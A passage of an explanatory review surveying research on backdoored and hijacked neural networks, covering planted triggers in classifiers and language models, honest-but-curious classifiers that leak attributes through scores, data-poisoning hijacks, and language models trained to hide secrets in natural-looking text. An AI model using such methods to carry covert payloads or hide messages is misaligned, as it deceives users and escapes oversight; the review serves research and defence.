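Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also used the calculator to test whether MGDA does better than a fixed weight of one third for each of the three losses. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Loss | Reading | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 95.76 | 0.99 | 9.59 |
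| Fixed weights | 94.48 | 94.03 | 93.13 |
| MGDA | 96.04 | 95.47 | 95.17 |

The paper describes MGDA's advantage on the main task as at least 3%, but the table gives 1.56 percentage points. The network learned both extra tasks quite well even with the fixed, untuned weights. MGDA also did better than mixing any fixed share of triggered images into the training batches, which is what an attacker who supplies data would have to do.

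Later work on multi-task learning gives further reason to doubt that fixed weights are a serious handicap. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses worked as well as or better than complex multi-task optimisers, provided that training also used standard single-task regularisation and stabilisation methods. They suggest that many of the specialised optimisers can be partly understood as regularisation. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which fixed weights match or beat the specialised methods, but notes that finding good fixed weights usually takes several training runs.

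A blind attacker can't make those runs or add regularisation to the owner's program, so a rule that sets the weights automatically is still useful to them. These experiments give little support to the stronger argument that no fixed combination can give the best model. Other attacks have worked with a fixed weight. *Transpose Attack* (2023) gives a general formula for training a hidden task into a network's weights, with a single fixed number to balance the two losses. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024), the tampered loss trains image classifiers to reproduce pictures from their training data, and the second loss has a weight of 100.

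### A trigger that occurs in ordinary text

Someone has to alter the image to trigger the backdoor in the face counter or the calculator. For the film-review classifier, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose a trigger that people write on their own, the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. They started with RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 IMDb film reviews to tell positive from negative. During training, the attack code replaced a random part of a review with the name and labelled the result positive.

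The backdoored classifier labelled 91.3% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 91.4% for the clean one. It labelled 98% of reviews with the trigger as positive, compared with 53% for the clean one. The backdoor also worked on real, unaltered reviews that contained the trigger, including one that complained that "even ed wood could have done a better job than this".

Here the two tasks require different answers on negative reviews that mention Ed Wood. But only a few of the 5,000 test reviews contain the name, so getting all of them wrong would hardly change the accuracy. The tasks conflict less in the face counter, because an ordinary picture would seldom have exactly that pixel off. They almost never require different answers to the same input, although they still compete for the same weights.

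The contribution is the trigger, and the second task itself is very simple. Every review that contains the name gets the same label, as in a classic backdoor, so the network only has to learn to detect the name.

### Does the second task use the first task's features?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test whether the face counter identifies people with the features it learned for counting them. This is plausible, because a network has to find faces to count them, and the features it uses to find them may also help to tell them apart. But there are at least two other possible explanations for their results.

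The features useful for identifying people may have been present before the network was trained to count faces. The ResNet18 started with weights from earlier training on other images, and Ghorbel and colleagues found that networks trained only on general images already produce representations that help to identify people. Alternatively, the second loss may have created the features, since training on triggered pictures rewards anything that distinguishes the four people, whether or not it helps with counting.

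To separate these explanations, one could train a clean counter, freeze its encoder, and train only a new last layer to name the four people. If this layer is much more accurate than one trained the same way on the pretrained network before it learned to count, then learning to count contributed to naming. One could also disable the parts of the backdoored network that matter most for counting and see whether naming fails too.

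The small loss of counting accuracy doesn't show whether the second task reuses the features learned for counting. A network with spare capacity could learn the second task separately, without harming the first. The two tasks can even use the same weights without sharing any features. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) hide a second network that appears only when someone uses a secret key to reorder the weights.

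Luzon and colleagues tested a second task that has little in common with the first. Their classifiers recognise objects in ordinary pictures and, when they receive an index pattern, output a piece of a memorised training picture. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, classified 71.4% of pictures correctly without the backdoor and 62.2% after memorising 5,000 pictures. Accuracy was no better when it memorised only 2,000 (61.9%), but a convolutional network that memorised 100 pictures lost no measurable accuracy. Larger networks could store more. The researchers conclude that conflicting tasks can coexist if there are enough parameters, but say it is unclear how far the tasks share them. The larger loss here (9.2 points, against 0.4 for the face counter) doesn't show that the face counter shares more parameters between its tasks, because storing thousands of pictures is also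 a much bigger job than recognising four people.

Some researchers measure how similar the two tasks are instead of looking inside the network. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and defines the distance between the main task and the backdoor task as the distance between their distributions. It is 0 when the tasks are identical and 1 when they are totally different. This distance helps predict how hard a backdoor is to detect, but it can't show whether a network uses the same features for both tasks, because two networks could solve the same pair of tasks in different ways and the distance would be the same for both.

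The gradients give more direct evidence. In the first worked example above, the two gradients were perpendicular, so a small step along one would have left the other task's loss almost unchanged. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measured this angle in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. They averaged the gradient over 1,024 clean images and did the same for triggered images. For a simple patch that always gives the same wrong label, the angle between the two averages was about 79 degrees at the end of training, and they count anything above roughly 70 degrees as perpendicular in practice. After ten passes through the data, this trigger already worked every time, while accuracy on clean images was only 71%.

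The angle was much smaller when the backdoor depended on what the image showed. When Zhang and colleagues trained versions in which the patch works on only one class of image, so that the network has to recognise that class as well as the patch, the angle was between 47 and 50 degrees. For a trigger made of a combination of ordinary image features, it was 43 degrees, close to the 42 degrees they report for a clean model. They take the smaller angles as a sign that the attack and the main task use overlapping parts of the network.

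If that is right, the face counter's second task should overlap with its first even more, since it depends on details of the faces. But the comparison is imperfect, because all of these backdoors produce a single wrong label, and a gradient shows which weights a task would change but doesn't identify the features it uses. The versions limited to one class also needed adversarial training to keep the patch from working on other classes. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training makes the angle smaller by itself, so it may account for some of the fall from 79 degrees.

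The most direct measurement comes from *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a study of the GAPERON language models. Their developers planted harmless triggers during training for researchers to study. When a certain sequence of three Latin words follows English text, the model continues in French or German. Lasnier and colleagues asked which attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, carry out the switch.

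The researchers used activation patching to find the trigger heads. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger of the same length as the real one. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. If the increase was large, they counted the head as a trigger head. They used a similar method, without any trigger, to find the heads that normally carry the output language, comparing English passages with the same passages in other languages.

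They then compared the ten most important heads in each group. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, between three and six of the ten were the same, far more than chance would produce. (The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43.) When they disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. Disabling the heads had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models. They attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data.

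This planted behaviour therefore reuses parts of the network that ordinary behaviour depends on. Reuse made sense because the models had already learned to write French and German as part of their main task, and the trigger only had to activate that ability. By contrast, the face counter's owner never trained it to tell people apart. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components or need new ones, but a planted task that requires a new ability seems the most likely to need at least some new components.

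## Carrying the hidden answer in the ordinary output

A planted task is useful to an attacker only if they can read its answers, which they usually have to do from the main task's output. The size and form of that output limit which planted tasks are possible, but attackers have found several ways around these limits.

### How much an output can hold

One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and an output with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A label with five possible values therefore carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, while identifying one of twenty equally likely people takes about 4.3. The label carries the full 2.3 bits only if all five values are equally common. In a lobby where the usual answer is "nobody", the attacker learns much less from each picture on average.

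The face counter can use the whole label for its second task because it stops counting when the pixel is off. A model that has to answer both questions at once can hide almost nothing in the label. If the label is always the correct head count, the attacker learns nothing from it beyond the head count. Such a model could, in principle, encode a message only through its mistakes.

Scores can carry far more information than a label alone. If a service returns five scores that are rounded to two decimals and add up to 1, there are about 4.6 million possible sets of scores, enough to encode 22 bits. Malekzadeh and colleagues point out that unrounded scores could in theory carry unlimited information, even enough to reconstruct the input picture. In practice, the amount is limited because the network has to learn the code from examples and still give the right label the highest score.

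A smile detector can carry a hidden answer in a single score. The detector returns the probability that a person is smiling, and an app treats anything above 0.5 as "yes", so 0.95 and 0.75 give the same answer. Suppose the supplier trained the detector to give more confident scores for people in one group than for people in another. Then 0.95 means a smiling person from the first group and 0.75 a smiling person from the second, while 0.05 and 0.25 mean people from the first and second groups who aren't smiling. The user sees a correct answer with a believable degree of confidence, and the supplier can also read the person's group from the score.

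### Honest-but-curious classifiers

Malekzadeh and colleagues call such a model an honest-but-curious classifier. In cryptography, an honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as it can from the data it receives. They define a classifier's honesty, $\delta^y$, as its accuracy on the main task. Its curiosity, $\delta^s$, is how accurately the supplier's secret decoder recovers the sensitive attribute from the scores on the same test inputs.

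The simplest construction mixes two separate classifiers. If $y$ and $s$ are their answers, each 0 or 1, the model returns

$$\hat{y} = 0.8\,y + 0.2\,s,$$

which can only be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. The user rounds it to get $y$, and the supplier can read both answers. On artificial data in which the two attributes were independent, this mixture was right every time on both. A single logistic regression, which can only draw one straight boundary, had to trade one for the other on the same data, with $\delta^y = 1.5 - \delta^s$. So the model needs enough capacity for both tasks, though here two logistic regressions were enough.

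A user who can inspect the model would notice two classifiers joined together. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore also trained single networks of an ordinary design, in two ways. The first uses the entropy of the scores,

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_i \hat{y}_i \log_2 \hat{y}_i,$$

which is low when the model is confident and high when it is hesitant. It is 0.29 bits for scores of 0.95 and 0.05, and 0.81 bits for 0.75 and 0.25. During training, the supplier adds a multiple of the entropy to the loss for people in one group and subtracts it for people in the other, so the network learns to be confident about the first group and hesitant about the second. To decode the attribute, the supplier compares the entropy with a threshold. This works only for attributes with two values.

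The second way is more general. The supplier trains a small decoder network alongside the classifier and adds the decoder's loss to the classifier's, so the two networks learn a shared code. The supplier keeps the decoder and gives users only the classifier.

Both methods worked well on a smile detector trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. An ordinary detector was right 92.2% of the time, and a decoder could infer a person's sex from its output with 68.2% accuracy, barely better than always guessing the more common sex (66.7%). When the supplier could see the logits, an honest-but-curious detector reached 92.4% on smiles and 97.2% on sex, compared with 97.7% for a classifier trained only to recognise sex. With softmax scores, the entropy method reached 91.7% on smiles and 94.2% on sex, although the user sends only one number.

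The attribute doesn't need to be related to smiling. An open mouth correlates strongly with a smile and wavy hair hardly at all, but the supplier could recover either from the logits about as well as a dedicated classifier could. The supplier scored only 76.7% on wavy hair, close to the dedicated classifier's 77.3%. How hard the attribute is to recognise seems to matter more than its link to the main task.

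In a harder test, the classifiers sorted faces into age groups and the decoder predicted which of five racial categories each face belonged to. Always guessing the most common category would give about 42% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Age groups | Classifier | Scores sent | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | Logits | 83.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | Honest-but-curious | Logits | 83.1 | 72.5 |
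| 2 | Honest-but-curious | Softmax | 81.9 | 53.8 |
| 5 | Ordinary | Logits | 62.2 | 49.2 |
| 5 | Honest-but-curious | Logits | 62.4 | 78.3 |
| 5 | Honest-but-curious | Softmax | 60.7 | 69.6 |

Logits reveal more than softmax scores because softmax discards part of the information in them. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax scores unchanged, so logits of 3 and 1 give the same scores as logits of 7 and 5 (0.88 and 0.12). A classifier with two logits can put its main answer in the difference between them and use their overall level, which softmax removes, for something else. Losing the level matters most when there are few labels, because it is one of only two numbers in a two-label output, compared with one of five in a five-label output. This fits the smaller gap in the lower half of the table.

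The supplier can recover the hidden answer more accurately from softmax scores by giving the second task more weight, but the user may notice lower accuracy on the main task. With two age groups, weighting the tasks equally raised accuracy on race from 53.8% to 71.5% and lowered accuracy on age to 65.7%.

Unusually uncertain outputs could also expose the model, since honest-but-curious classifiers tend to have higher entropy. With three age groups and three racial categories, average entropy rose from 0.48 bits in an ordinary classifier to 0.63 in one that coded race into its logits. But when Malekzadeh and colleagues added a penalty for high entropy, the average fell to 0.36 bits, below the ordinary classifier's, and accuracy on race dropped only from 83.0% to 82.0%. A more serious restriction is that the supplier must choose the sensitive attribute before training and needs examples labelled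 with both attributes.

### Hijacking a model through its training data

An attacker who controls only some of the training examples can't add a term to the loss or train a decoder alongside the model. Salem and colleagues assume an attacker with this limited control who also sees only the model's final label. The attacker has a dataset for the second task and assigns each class in it to one of the owner's labels. If the owner's model recognises ten kinds of object and the attacker wants to read digits, "airplane" might stand for 0 and "automobile" for 1. The pairing can be arbitrary as long as the attacker keeps to it.

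Pictures of digits labelled "airplane" would stand out among object photographs, so the attacker disguises them. A separate network redraws each picture to look like one of the owner's while keeping the features that the second task needs. The attacker disguises later queries in the same way, so the disguise also works as a trigger. The hijacked models classified disguised digits almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on undisguised ones.

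Salem and colleagues tested the attack with handwritten digits (MNIST), ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and eight combinations of facial attributes (CelebA). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the accuracy when the attacker doesn't use the disguise.

| Main task | Planted task | Main, clean model | Main, hijacked | Planted, disguised | Planted, undisguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
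| Objects | Digits | 89.7 | 89.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Faces | Digits | 80.4 | 81.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Objects | Faces | 89.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 | 80.0 |
| Faces | Objects | 80.4 | 84.2 | 56.8 | 86.8 |

(Salem and colleagues swap the disguised figures for the last two rows in one passage, and elsewhere give the lower one as 58.6%. The table follows the majority of their statements.)

Digits are easy to plant because they are simple and look nothing like the owner's pictures. The face result is also fairly strong, since the clean face model scored only 80.4%. In the last row, the disguise lowers the score by 30 points, so the attacker has to choose between a planted task that works well and pictures that pass for the owner's. Even the disguised pictures have visible artefacts.

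The attack also needs a lot of data. In the main experiments, the attacker added 40,000 pictures to the 50,000 in the object dataset, so 44% of the total came from the attacker. For digits, 10,000 were enough to reach the same 99%. For faces, halving the number to 20,000 lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 63.2%. An owner who pools data from many small contributors would rarely accept that much from one of them, so the attacker would usually have to pose as several.

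*Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) applies the same scheme to models that several parties train together without pooling their data. The attacker first runs examples of the second task through the model to decide which label should stand for each class. If the model already gives most examples of a class the same label, using that label for the class leaves the model less to learn.

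In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) planted text tasks in image classifiers by blending features of a text into a picture. The hijacked classifiers sorted news articles into five topics with 94% to 95% accuracy, and Yelp reviews by star rating with 65% to 68% accuracy. Their accuracy on pictures fell by less than two percentage points.

The text result overstates the image classifier's ability, because the attacker first runs each text through a language model already trained on the same task. An attacker who has to run this model before every query also saves much less computing, which weakens that motive for the attack.

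In all these attacks, the attacker reads only the label, so the planted task can have no more classes than the main task. Salem and colleagues tried to get around this by querying the model twice for each picture, first to find a group of classes and then to pick a class within it. Two answers from a ten-label model could in principle distinguish 100 classes, but accuracy fell below 30% in their test on digits.

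### Hiding an answer in a text

A model that writes text has much more room in its output for a hidden answer than a classifier does. A translation model, for example, can translate the same sentence in many acceptable ways. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called Ditto, which hides the answer in the choice of common words such as articles and prepositions. The attacker divides these words into groups, one for each class of the planted task, and adds training examples whose translations use more words from the group for the right class. Later the attacker sends the model an ordinary sentence, counts the words from each group in the translation, giving rarer words more weight, and picks the group with the highest total.

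The researchers planted three tasks in separate models that translate English into German. One hijacked model classified news articles into four topics with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for a model trained only for that task. Another classified film reviews as positive or negative with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for a dedicated model, and the third classified tweets by three kinds of sentiment with 55.3% accuracy, compared with 69.1%. Translation quality on ordinary text hardly changed. The clean model scored 28.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the hijacked models scored between 28.2 and 29.0. A single model could also learn all three tasks with almost no loss.

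Ditto also worked on a summarising model, but it was less effective on one that continues a text freely, with only 67.5% accuracy on film reviews. Si and colleagues suggest that such a model can stray from its prompt, so the telltale words are less likely to appear.

Si and colleagues describe Ditto as having no trigger because the attacker doesn't alter the input, but the kind of text probably acts as one. In one experiment, the same word groups had opposite meanings in two sets of film reviews. Accuracy was only 1.0 and 2.6 points lower than when the meanings matched, so the model must have recognised which set a review came from.

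Ditto needs a smaller share of the training data than the image attacks. For film reviews, the attacker added 63,450 examples to about 4.5 million, or 1.4% of the total. Si and colleagues give this share as 0.0139%, which is an error. With a tenth as many added examples, accuracy was close to chance.

Hiding the answer affects the text that carries it. When the attacker altered the translations only slightly, accuracy was 53%, and BLEU against ordinary translations of the same reviews was 41.9. With the heaviest changes, accuracy rose to 89% and BLEU fell to 14.9. In one altered summary, "his future wife, who becomes his slave" became "his then wife, whom becomes an slave". Si and colleagues argue that small grammatical errors wouldn't surprise anyone in data collected from the internet, but someone who read a few summaries like this one would probably suspect a fault.

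Naming one of four news topics takes only two bits, and a text can carry more than that. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take 32-bit secrets from their prompts and hide them in natural-looking text. The recipient recovered the secret with 87% accuracy from one output and over 97% by combining three.

### More classes than labels

For classifiers, the limit on classes disappears if the attacker can read the logits. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CAMH*, describe an attacker who controls the whole training run, such as a contractor or someone who uploads models to a public repository. The attacker adds one more layer after the logits. If the model $f$ has $C_1$ labels and the planted task has $C_2$ classes, the extra layer $h$ turns $C_1$ logits into $C_2$ scores, and the hidden answer is the class with the highest score in

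$$h(f(x + \delta)),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every query. Training adjusts $f$, $h$ and $\delta$ together. The attacker then releases $f$ alone, which has the expected number of outputs, and applies $h$ privately to the logits it returns.

The extra layer only computes weighted sums of the logits, but this is enough to separate many classes. With two logits, the network maps each input to a point on a plane, and it could place each hidden class in a different direction from the centre. The layer would then pick the nearest direction, and there could be many more than two directions.

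He and colleagues planted a task with 43 classes of German road sign in a network that reads house numbers and has only ten labels. The network recognised the signs with about 79% accuracy, which was 85% of a dedicated network's accuracy, and kept 98.6% of its accuracy on house numbers. When the main task was reading handwritten digits, accuracy on the signs was only somewhat above 60% of the dedicated network's. He and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the combination of many extra classes and very different pictures.

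They also say that their attack is the first to overcome the class limit. This may be true of attacks called model hijacking, but in 2021 Malekzadeh and colleagues had already recovered five racial categories from the logits of a two-label classifier, using a decoder that does the same job as the private layer. The layer also adds little when the hidden task has no more classes than the main task. With ten classes in each task, a network trained without the layer or the pattern reached 92.2% of dedicated accuracy, compared with 94.7% with both.

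He and colleagues rebuilt Salem and colleagues' disguised-data attack and tried to use it to hide a house-number recognition task in a handwritten-digit classifier. The rebuilt attack did no better than guessing, while their own attack reached over 94% of the accuracy of a model trained only for the hidden task. The comparison is uneven because He and colleagues' attacker runs the training and sees the logits, while Salem and colleagues' attacker can do neither. A service that returns only labels would stop the attack with extra classes but not the one with disguised data.

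### Hijacking through distilled datasets

Attackers who supply data can also succeed with far fewer examples. Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a small set of synthetic pictures that train a model nearly as well as the original, or at least much better than the same number of ordinary pictures would. Developers can save time by downloading such a set to fine-tune a pretrained model. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a second task in the set. Their attacker disguises examples of the second task, much as Salem and colleagues do, then distils them and publishes the result without knowing what kind of network the victim will train.

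With 50 synthetic pictures per class (500 for a ten-class task), the victim's model was over 96% accurate on planted tasks with ten classes and over 64% accurate on those with 100. With 25 pictures per class, accuracy on the ten-class tasks was above 84%. The attack also worked when the victim used a different type of network from the one the attacker had used for distillation. Because this attack also maps the planted task's classes onto the main task's labels, the limit on the number of classes applies here too.

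The hijacked models' accuracy on the main task was within 1.5 points of that of a model trained on a clean distilled set. That comparison is fair to the attack, but the main-task accuracy was still poor. The hijacked models recognised the ten kinds of object about 64% to 68% of the time, while a clean network of a similar type, trained by He and colleagues on the full dataset, reached 88%. The attack therefore threatens developers who would accept such a loss for faster training.

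A developer might also mix real pictures into the distilled set. Shi and colleagues found that this hardly weakened the planted task until real data made up more than about 70% of the mixture. Accuracy on the main task didn't improve much before that point either.

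## Using an unmodified model for a different task

An attacker who can't influence training can still use a finished model for a different task. If they have the weights, they can build a new model from a copy of the old one. If they can see only the model's internal features or scores, they can compare these with the features or scores of known examples. If they can only make ordinary queries, they have to change the inputs.

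### Fine-tuning a copy of the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can use transfer learning to adapt it to a new task, which Song and Shmatikov call re-purposing. This doesn't require the original training data, so deleting that data after training doesn't prevent re-purposing.

In their image and text networks, Song and Shmatikov kept the trained convolutional layers, reset all the later layers to random weights and fine-tuned the result on labelled data for the new task. This dataset was 2% to 10% of the size of the original. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on the same small datasets. The table shows how many percentage points the re-purposed model gained over the one trained from scratch.

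| Main task and new task | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender to identity (FaceScrub) | 7.0 | 15.1 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Age to author (tweets) | 13.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Review score to author (Yelp) | 5.6 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Gender to race (UTKFace) | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Indoor or outdoor to type of scene | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Identity to whether two heads share a photo | 1.3 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
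| Mortality risk to age band (medical records) | −0.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

Song and Shmatikov write that the re-purposed models always did better, but on medical records these models did worse at three of the five sizes. Each record is a list of 112 yes-or-no entries, so the records may have little equivalent to a picture's edges and shapes for a network to learn in advance.

The other gains are real but uneven. The gain for identity goes from 7 points to 15 and back to 7 as the dataset grows, so no single figure represents it well. The networks for scenes and heads started with layers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Unless the comparison networks started with the same layers, some of the gain for scenes and heads came from ImageNet rather than the main task.

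The same operation can also harm the model's owner. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who keeps the encoder of a stolen image model, attaches new final layers and lightly fine-tunes the result. Owners can often prove theft with fingerprints, which are secret test inputs that produce distinctive responses from their model. Existing fingerprints fail if the stolen model's output changes from labels to, say, outlines of objects. *UniReFP* presents this as a new attack. Song and Shmatikov used the same method in 2019, but the damage to evidence of ownership is a different problem.

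### Matching scores with known examples

SnatchML, the attack by Ghorbel and colleagues, needs no weights and no training. The attacker runs the model on one labelled example of each class in the second task and stores the results, which can be logits or the features of a hidden layer. They then run the model on an unknown input and choose the class of the closest stored example:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \ell_p, \qquad p = \arg\min_{i \in \{1, \dots, m\}} \delta\big(\zeta(x_i), \zeta(x)\big)$$

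Here $x_i$ is the example of class $i$, $\ell_i$ is its label, $m$ is the number of classes, $\zeta$ gives the logits or features, and $\delta$ measures distance.

Suppose an emotion model returns three logits, for happiness, sadness and surprise, and the attacker has one photograph each of Ana, Ben and Carla. The logits are (1, 2, 0) for Ana, (3, 1, 0) for Ben and (2, 3, 2) for Carla. A new picture gets (1, 3, 0). Its distance is 1 from Ana, $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ from Ben and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ from Carla, so the attacker concludes that it shows Ana. The predicted label alone wouldn't distinguish Ana from Carla, because the model labels both of their photographs "sad".

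Suppose Ana smiles in the next picture and its logits are (4, 1, 0). These are 1 away from Ben's and about 3.2 from Ana's, so the attacker wrongly names Ben. An emotion model's logits should change with a person's expression, but the attacker needs each person's logits to stay the same.

Even so, the attack often worked. Ghorbel and colleagues trained emotion recognisers on CK+, a set of video clips of people making facial expressions, and used them to identify 85 people from that set in new pictures. With a simple convolutional network, the closest match was right over 40% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. A network they trained openly on both tasks reached 98%. The attack worked less well with MobileNet and a vision transformer, where the right person was among the five closest matches no more than about 30% of the time.

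The attack also worked on strangers. On Olivetti, a set of 400 photographs of 40 people who were not in the training data, the closest match was right over 60% of the time with two of the four networks, compared with 2.5% for guessing. (A later table gives lower figures for these two networks, at most 33% on CK+ and 56% on Olivetti.)

Accuracy reached nearly 100% in two further tests, but the tests were probably too easy. One used pictures of nine celebrities, in which an image generator had added expressions to neutral photographs. The other used 47 computer-generated faces. Pictures of the same person may have been almost identical apart from the expression, and networks trained on pictures of everyday objects also scored 99% to 100%.

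SnatchML was much weaker at inferring gender. Using models trained to predict age or ethnicity, it was right 53% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy for ethnicity was 27% to 42%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five groups. But about 42% of the faces in the dataset, UTKFace, belong to one group, so always choosing that group would also be right about 42% of the time unless the test pictures were balanced.

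The matching rule is probably part of the problem. On the same dataset, Song and Shmatikov trained an attack model that predicted race from a gender classifier with 62.2% accuracy, while matching reached at most 41%. A single photograph can represent one person fairly well, but not all women. Even for identity, an attacker with more data can do better than matching. Ghorbel and colleagues trained a network to identify people from the convolutional emotion model, and it was right 84% of the time, compared with 29% for matching logits.

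The method also works on data other than pictures of faces. A model trained to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs on X-rays also separated viral from bacterial pneumonia with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models sorted electrical recordings of the heart into five types of heartbeat. Ghorbel and colleagues used only the five logits from one of these models to identify which of 90 people a recording came from, and were right 29.7% of the time. The paper gives chance as 0.11%, but for 90 people it is about 1.1%, so the attack was about 27 times better than guessing.

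The attack gets harder as the second task grows. Ghorbel and colleagues trained networks to recognize 2 to 10 digits and used them to identify 4 to 40 people. Accuracy generally fell as the number of people per digit rose, although one network was still over 80% accurate with five times as many people as digits.

### Does it matter which model the attacker uses?

Ghorbel and colleagues' other experiments suggest that an emotion model is a poor choice for identifying people, even though it has to process faces in detail. The table shows the percentage of closest matches that were correct. The figures for the emotion model come from the later, lower set.

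| Network | Trained on | CK+, features | CK+, logits | Olivetti, features | Olivetti, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional | Emotions | 33 | 30 | 56 | 32 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet photographs | 65 | 63 | 91 | 87 |
| ResNet-50 | Ten kinds of object | 65 | 45 | 94 | 64 |
| Simple convolutional | Nothing (random weights) | 67 | 47 | not tested | not tested |

The ImageNet network has the advantage of 1,000 logits, but ResNet-50 does better than the emotion model with only ten. The random network also does better, though there are doubts about how that test was labelled. Training on emotions may have made people harder to identify, because the network had to give the same answer for different people with the same expression. This explanation is likely but not certain, since the networks differ in design and the test set-ups may differ too.

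An attacker who already has the pictures therefore gains little ability from hijacking an emotion recogniser. They could get better results by downloading a general image model or a proper face recogniser. Hijacking mainly helps them hide their purpose, like the authority that tracks a minority with a model it bought for something else. An attacker who sees the scores or features but not the pictures does gain a new ability, if they can also run the model on known examples.

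A similar test with sound suggests that an unrelated model may contribute little. Ghorbel and colleagues used the heart-signal models to recognise ten spoken digits. The closest match was right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The right digit was among the five closest matches 61% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reprogramming a model through its inputs

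An attacker who can read only a model's labels or scores can use them for a different task by changing the inputs. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced this idea in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They took networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and used them to count squares. They put a small picture of the squares in the middle of a large frame of coloured pixels and assigned a number to each of ten labels, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

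The attacker computes $h_g(f(h_f(\tilde{x})))$ for a small picture $\tilde{x}$, where $h_f$ adds the frame, $f$ is the model and $h_g$ translates the label. The frame is the same for every picture, so once the attacker has it, they need only ordinary queries. Finding it in 2018 required the weights, because Elsayed and colleagues used gradients to adjust the frame's pixels, much as a developer would adjust a network's weights. For one network, the frame around a handwritten digit had about 266,000 adjustable values, so the attacker trains something quite large even though the model doesn't change.

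Across six networks, the reprogrammed models counted squares with 98% to nearly 100% accuracy and read digits with 95% to 98% accuracy, but recognised the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 with only 59% to 69% accuracy. The researchers could also hide the digit and the frame inside an ordinary photograph, though accuracy was lower.

The frame can't contain the answer, because it is the same for a picture of three squares and a picture of ten. So the model has to do at least the work of telling the pictures apart. Elsayed and colleagues explain why a linear model couldn't do this. Its score would be

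$$v_x \cdot \tilde{x} + v_\theta \cdot \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the frame and $v_x$ and $v_\theta$ are the model's weights for the picture and the frame. The second term is the same for every picture. It could make one label more likely overall, but it couldn't change how the model weighs the pixels of $\tilde{x}$. In a deep network, the frame can change which neurons respond to the picture, and therefore how the network processes it.

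Elsayed and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether a model used this way relies on what it learned for its main task. Five of the six untrained networks they tested read digits with only 10% to 45% accuracy, which suggested that training mattered. But trained networks read digits with about 97% accuracy even after the researchers shuffled the pixels. Shuffled digits look nothing like photographs, so a resemblance between the two tasks can't explain the result.

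Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, showed that the untrained networks had failed largely because of their normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no such averages, so its normalisation layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić set the averages by running 50 images of random noise through each network, without changing the random weights. They also blended the digit faintly into the whole picture instead of placing it in the middle. Five of their six random networks then read digits with 89% to 92% accuracy, and the sixth reached 72%. Results were broadly similar on two harder sets of small pictures, one of clothes and one of handwritten Japanese characters, though accuracy was lower in several cases.

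Englert and Lazić also proved that a small random network can be reprogrammed. In a network with one hidden layer, some neurons push the score towards the right answer for the new task and others push it away. The attacker can choose an input pattern that suppresses the unhelpful neurons and leaves the rest alone. For certain simple two-class tasks, accuracy can come as close to 100% as one likes, provided that the input is large enough and has at least as many dimensions as there are hidden neurons. In another result, long training on certain data reduced the accuracy of any such pattern to chance. For easy tasks like reading digits, then, the attacker may need only many varied neurons to select from. Harder tasks, such as recognising the objects in CIFAR-10, could depend on trained features, but they leave these tasks to future work.

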